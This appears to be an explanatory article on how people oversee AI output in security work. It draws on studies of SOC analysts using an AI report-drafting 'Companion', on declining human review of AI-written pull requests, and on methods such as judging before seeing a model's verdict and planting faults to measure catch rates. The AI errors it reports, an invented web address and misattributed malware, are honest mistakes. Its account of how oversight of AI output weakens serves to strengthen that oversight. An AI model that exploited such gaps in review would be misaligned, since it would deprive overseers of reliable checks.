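*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust than the public. Their training may be the reason, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and only 45% of those invited completed the survey.

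People can also trust a tool too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew had rejected the ship's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In a SOC, an analyst who has closed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a real one. Liu and Gao cite research showing that false alarms often cause this kind of distrust.

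It's unclear whether better models reduce the problem. Some of the 25 SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) argued that over-reliance would matter less if the model made fewer errors. But in earlier experiments that Kahn and colleagues cite, people showed more automation bias with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

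A better model can reduce the number of errors that get through even if analysts become worse at catching them. Suppose a model makes errors in 100 of 1,000 summaries and analysts catch 65% of them, so 35 get through. A better model makes only 20 errors, but the analysts have grown used to good summaries and catch 20%, so 16 get through. If an update later brings the model back to 100 errors before anyone notices, and analysts still catch only 20%, 80 will get through, more than twice as many as at the start.

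### What analysts did with 108 drafted tickets

The study closest to everyday work with log summaries is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university SOC, with two doctoral students working as tier 1 analysts. They built an AI "Companion" that takes an alert, queries the SOC's log sources, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts the closing report. The Companion could read data but not change anything. It ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on a single machine in the SOC.

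Six analysts, all with at least six months' experience, used the Companion on 108 real tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. To reduce the risk of missed mistakes, the researchers offered it only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced. Use was voluntary, and three of the six handled 100 of the tickets.

The analysts reused at least part of the draft's text in 98 reports (91%) and the entire text in 35, but they agreed with its verdict in only 72 tickets (67%). This table shows where they disagreed, with some cells calculated from the published totals.

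| Draft verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the analysts' 36 changes, 34 made the verdict less serious, and the analysts accepted all 38 benign drafts. Banstola and colleagues regard the changes as a sign that the analysts didn't trust the Companion blindly. That is fair for the alarms, but the changes aren't evidence of it for the benign drafts.

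The analysts may have been right each time. Most alerts are harmless, and the analysts had information that the Companion lacked. Of the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign, 15 concerned a type of network tunnel that students often set up on their own devices. But nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so a missed attack among the 38 would not appear in the data. An automated analysis does most harm when it wrongly labels an attack benign, and the study has no evidence that analysts would notice this error. The models in Liu and Gao's experiments had a similar weakness, accepting false assurances more readily than false alarms.

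Two mistakes show what the analysts could catch. In one ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any query result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. In another, the alert's reference notes linked to a page about a known piece of malware, and the Companion reported that malware as if it were on the machine. The analyst closed that ticket as benign. Both mistakes made the alert look worse than it was, and both were false claims in the draft rather than omissions.

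Analysts rarely asked follow-up questions like the one about the web address. In 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent the Companion no message after the opening request. They could still have checked its work elsewhere, and in 51 tickets they added their own screenshots. In 26 tickets, they deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty before filing. Sometimes they had the local knowledge to settle the question, but in a chain of reports such deletions can also turn a "possible" attack into a definite one, whether a person or a model makes them.

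The time savings are uncertain. Of the two analysts with the most tickets, one took a median of 9.9 minutes and estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand, while the other took 7.6 and estimated about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes and estimated 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%, but nobody timed the work without the Companion.

### Other evidence from security teams

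Analysts elsewhere have used models for narrower jobs. Singh and colleagues recorded 3,090 queries from 45 SOC analysts over ten months. According to Banstola and colleagues, the analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical data and wording their messages, and made the decisions themselves. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that 41% of the queries were one-offs. Singh and colleagues' study describes what analysts ask for, so it can't be used to estimate how many wrong answers they accept.

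In a study by Kramer and colleagues involving 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, the incident summaries that a model wrote alone contained omissions and errors. When analysts and the model worked together, the analysts had less work and the summaries were more readable and consistent, though this doesn't establish that they were accurate. An analyst who helps write a summary has to look at the incident, which may be a better safeguard than reading a finished text.

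Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its own product, Security Copilot, with 149 novices. Ndichu and colleagues report that those with the product worked 25.9% faster, with a 46.2% gain on summarising an incident. Participants knew whether they had the product, and the results have not been peer reviewed. The trial measured how well novices did with a working assistant and did not test whether they noticed when it was wrong.

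A team that gives a model to its newest analysts to speed them up should therefore be careful. The analysts may save a lot of time, but Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which inexperienced physicians were more likely than experienced ones to change their minds when a system disagreed with them. The researchers in the university SOC avoided this problem by giving the Companion only to experienced analysts.

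### Experts need to agree on what counts as a fault

A second reviewer is less useful if the two reviewers can't agree on what to look for. Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners to score a sample of the GenIaC-SecBench scenarios and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

| Question about the scenario | Agreement between the three practitioners |
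|---|---|
| Is it realistic? | 0.391 |
| Does it contain invented services or features? | 0.266 |
| Is the architecture coherent? | 0.210 |
| Does it pose a real security decision? | 0.059 |

On the last question, the practitioners agreed barely more often than chance. Shaw takes this as a sign that human security evaluation is difficult. The wording may also have contributed, since "a real security decision" could mean many things. Kappa can also be low when most ratings are the same, as in the earlier example of a model that called every alert benign. The practitioners were rating requests, so the figure doesn't mean they would disagree about an open port in a finished file.

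Written definitions can help reviewers agree. In the university SOC, two researchers classified how analysts had used each draft. They first classified 30 tickets separately, compared their answers and rewrote the definitions. On the other 78 tickets, their kappa was 0.965. A review team shouldn't expect a figure that high, because deciding whether an analyst reused a paragraph is much easier than judging whether a change is secure. But a team can easily copy the procedure by having two reviewers go through the same 30 changes separately, discuss every disagreement and write down what they decide, for example that any account outside the company needs a named owner.

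### Review when the amount of code doubles

Reviewers also have less time for each change when a model writes more of the code. Most teams review code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can comment on before they become part of the project.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technical director set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to the goal after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

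The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A growing share of the human reviews were approvals without a comment.

Those percentages understate how much code went unread. If a company goes from 1,000 pull requests a month to 2,000 and the share reviewed by people falls from 89% to 68%, the number without human review rises from 110 to 640. People would still be reviewing more pull requests, 1,360 instead of 890.

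He and colleagues found no rise in reversed changes or later fixes. That is reassuring about code that visibly breaks, but less so about security. A program with permission to delete every bucket in the account still works, so nobody has a reason to reverse the change. The study also covered only one company, which gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools.

Public projects have a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author was less likely to review a pull request if it had traces of AI authorship, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.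 Agents wrote 72% of the comments.

The pull requests that people do review may need more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The figures are more consistent with reviewers having too much AI-written code and looking closely at only part of it than with reviewers no longer caring about it.

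Some teams have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes instructions from the software company StrongDM that forbid people to review code. Most teams that check infrastructure code will keep some human review, so they have to decide which changes a person will read properly.

### Judging before seeing the model's verdict

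The simplest protection against wrong advice is for the reviewer to form a view first. Liu and Gao cite research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation.

For a log summary, the analyst opens the alert with the summary hidden, runs the standard queries for that type of alert and records a verdict. For the SSH alert, the query results include one successful login from the attacker's address, so the analyst would probably choose "high" before seeing the model's rating of "low". For code, the reviewer first reads the request and writes down the expected resources and who should have access. For the reports bucket, the reviewer would write down the auditors' account number, so the contractor's number in the code would stand out.

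Doing this for every alert would use up the time the summary was meant to save. A team can instead do it for the most serious alert types and a random sample of the rest. The sample should include plenty of alerts that the model labels benign, because the analysts in the university SOC never overturned a benign label.

The recorded verdicts also let the team measure its own automation bias. Suppose analysts handle 200 such alerts, and later investigation settles the right answers. These numbers are invented:

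| | Right after seeing the model's verdict | Wrong after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 150 | 6 |
| Wrong alone | 24 | 20 |

The model's advice raises analysts' accuracy from 78% (156 of 200) to 87% (174 of 200). But in six cases, it led an analyst to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Those six cases are only 3% of all alerts. If the model was wrong in 15 of the 156 cases that the analysts got right alone, they are also 40% of the cases in which a correct analyst received wrong advice. To interpret a rate from another study, the reader needs to know which of these two rates it is.

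For scores rather than verdicts, researchers use the weight of advice. If $I$ is a person's first estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

An analyst who first rates severity at 3 out of 10, sees the model's 8 and settles on 6 has moved 60% of the way towards the model's rating, a weight of $(6-3)/(8-3) = 0.6$. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and in one study of cancer risk, family doctors moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. Because moving towards good advice is sensible, the team should calculate the weight separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. If the two weights are about the same, the analysts can't tell good advice from bad.

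### Giving small changes with wide access the most time

The number of lines changed in infrastructure code is a poor guide to the danger, but many teams spend more time reviewing larger changes. Changing `s3:GetObject` to `s3:GetObject*` adds one character and can allow access to every old version of a file. Shaw's warning that short files get too little review applies here, even if the benchmark overstates their relative risk.

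It is better to sort by what the change affects. This command lists the planned changes that are likely to involve access:

```
jq -r '.resource_changes[]
  | select(.change.actions != ["no-op"])
  | select(.type | test("iam|policy|security_group|permission|grant|acl|public_access"))
  | .address' review.json
```

The search covers only resource type names, so it misses access settings inside other resources, such as a database's `publicly_accessible` setting. Each team will need to add its own such settings. The list of deletions from the earlier section belongs in the same queue.

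Suppose a team has ten hours a week to review 200 changes. If it divides the time equally, each change gets three minutes, which is hardly enough to compare two access policies. If 30 of the changes affect access or delete something, the team can spend 12 minutes on each of those. That leaves four hours for the other 170, or about 85 seconds each. A quick look combined with validation and a scan may be enough for a longer timeout or a new label.

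If the number of changes doubles again, the same ten hours allow ten minutes for each of 60 sensitive changes and leave no time for the rest. The team then has to add reviewers, accept fewer changes or decide openly that some changes will go through on automated checks alone. Otherwise, reviewers will make that decision themselves by approving changes they haven't read.

### Evidence next to each claim

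People check more when checking is easy. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations made people rely too much on an AI. They also cite research in which explanations helped when verifying the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A fluent paragraph explaining why an alert is harmless may therefore do more harm than good if the analyst can't quickly test it.

At the university SOC, for example, the Companion first reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts didn't want to rely on it, and one repeated every query by hand. The researchers then had the system attach a screenshot of each source page to the draft. The Companion's language model couldn't produce images, so the analysts could be sure it hadn't invented the pages.

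Use of the Companion rose from almost nothing in the first four weeks to 47.9% of the SOC's tickets in the last four. The screenshots probably helped, but the researchers also changed the report layout, and analysts began writing their own instructions for the Companion. Only three tickets came before the screenshots, too few to separate these effects.

More use doesn't mean better checking. A screenshot proves that a page exists, but not that it relates to the alert. In the malware ticket, the Companion looked up the malware from the reference notes. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine, but there was no evidence connecting the malware to the machine. Drafts in an analyst's preferred layout may carry a similar risk, because a familiar layout doesn't make the contents more accurate. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98.2% when analysts had written the instructions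 themselves and 69.8% with the original instructions.

A useful display puts the log events beside each claim and adds the answers to the standard queries, whether or not the summary mentions them. For the SSH summary, part of it might look like this:

| Claim in the summary | Evidence from the log |
|---|---|
| Six failed attempts on admin and deploy | Four failures: e2, e3, e4, e5 |
| maria closed port 22 to the internet at 14:16 | Rule removed at 14:16:30: e9 |
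| Nothing | **One successful login from 203.0.113.12: e6** |

The last row is the most important, because the evidence beside a claim can't reveal an event that no claim mentions. A program should fill in the right-hand column directly from the log. If the model fills it in, the reviewer has to check that column too.

For code, the matching display shows the wording of the request beside the relevant part of the plan, along with the old and new versions of any access policy.

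### Planted faults for people

A team can measure its own catch rate, which it can't get from published work. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a way to do this for a whole SOC. A program injects a known attack into the monitored network, the analysts investigate as usual, and the program compares their report with the details of the attack. Because the report follows a template, simple text matching can check whether it has the right source address and other details. The researchers tested the method with 124 master's students, who worked in pairs as tier 1 analysts.

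The same idea works for reviewing code and summaries. For code, the team adds a fault to a proposed change and blocks the pipeline from applying that change, even if the reviewer approves it. For summaries, closed alerts are the safest to use. The team edits the old summary, for example by removing an important event, and puts the alert back in the queue with its original log. Nobody should alter the summary of a live alert, because an analyst might close the alert before anyone corrects the text.

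Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted faults but not which items contain them. The scoring rules, including the count of clean items rejected, are the same as for model reviewers. Team results are better to report than individual ones, because eight faults per person are too few to rank anyone and people who worry about their score will flag more harmless items.

Suppose the reviewers catch 26 of 40 planted faults. The catch rate is 65%, but with so few faults it is uncertain. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

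$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.65$ and $n = 40$, the interval is about 50% to 78%. If the team changes its procedure and catches 32 of the next 40 errors, its catch rate has risen to 80%, but the improvement could still be due to chance. A year's results give a more reliable estimate than a month's.

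People tend to plant faults they know about, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share of the faults that nobody has thought of. Real errors from past incidents and from the team's own models make a better test.

### What a scanner and a reviewer miss together

A reviewer who catches 65% of faults sounds like a good addition to a scanner that catches 70%. If their misses are independent, the scanner misses 30%, the reviewer misses 35% of those, and

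$$0.30 \times 0.35 = 0.105$$

so 10.5% of faults get past both. But faults that are hard for a scanner are often hard for a person too. An address range that is slightly too wide breaks no rule and looks normal. If the reviewer misses 70% of the faults that the scanner missed, the result is

$$0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.21$$

Twice as many faults get through, even though neither catch rate has changed. This is what would happen to 100 faults:

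| | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner catches | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Scanner misses | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The scanner had already found 56 of the reviewer's 65 catches, so only nine are new. A reviewer who sees the scanner's report first may do even worse on the other 21, because a clean report suggests that nothing is left to find.

To decide whether human review is worthwhile, the team therefore needs the catch rate for faults that the scanner misses, not the overall catch rate. In a test with 40 mixed faults, the scanner might miss 12. If the reviewers caught 4 of those, the 95% interval would run from 14% to 61%, which is too wide to be very useful. If the test instead used 40 faults that the scanner misses, and the reviewers caught 12, the catch rate would be 30%, with an interval of 18% to 45%.

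When reviewers keep missing the same type of fault, adding a policy rule may help more than adding another reviewer. For instance, if they repeatedly overlook account numbers from outside the organization, the team can list the approved accounts and have a rule reject all others. The reviewers then have more time for faults they can find only by knowing what the owner wanted.
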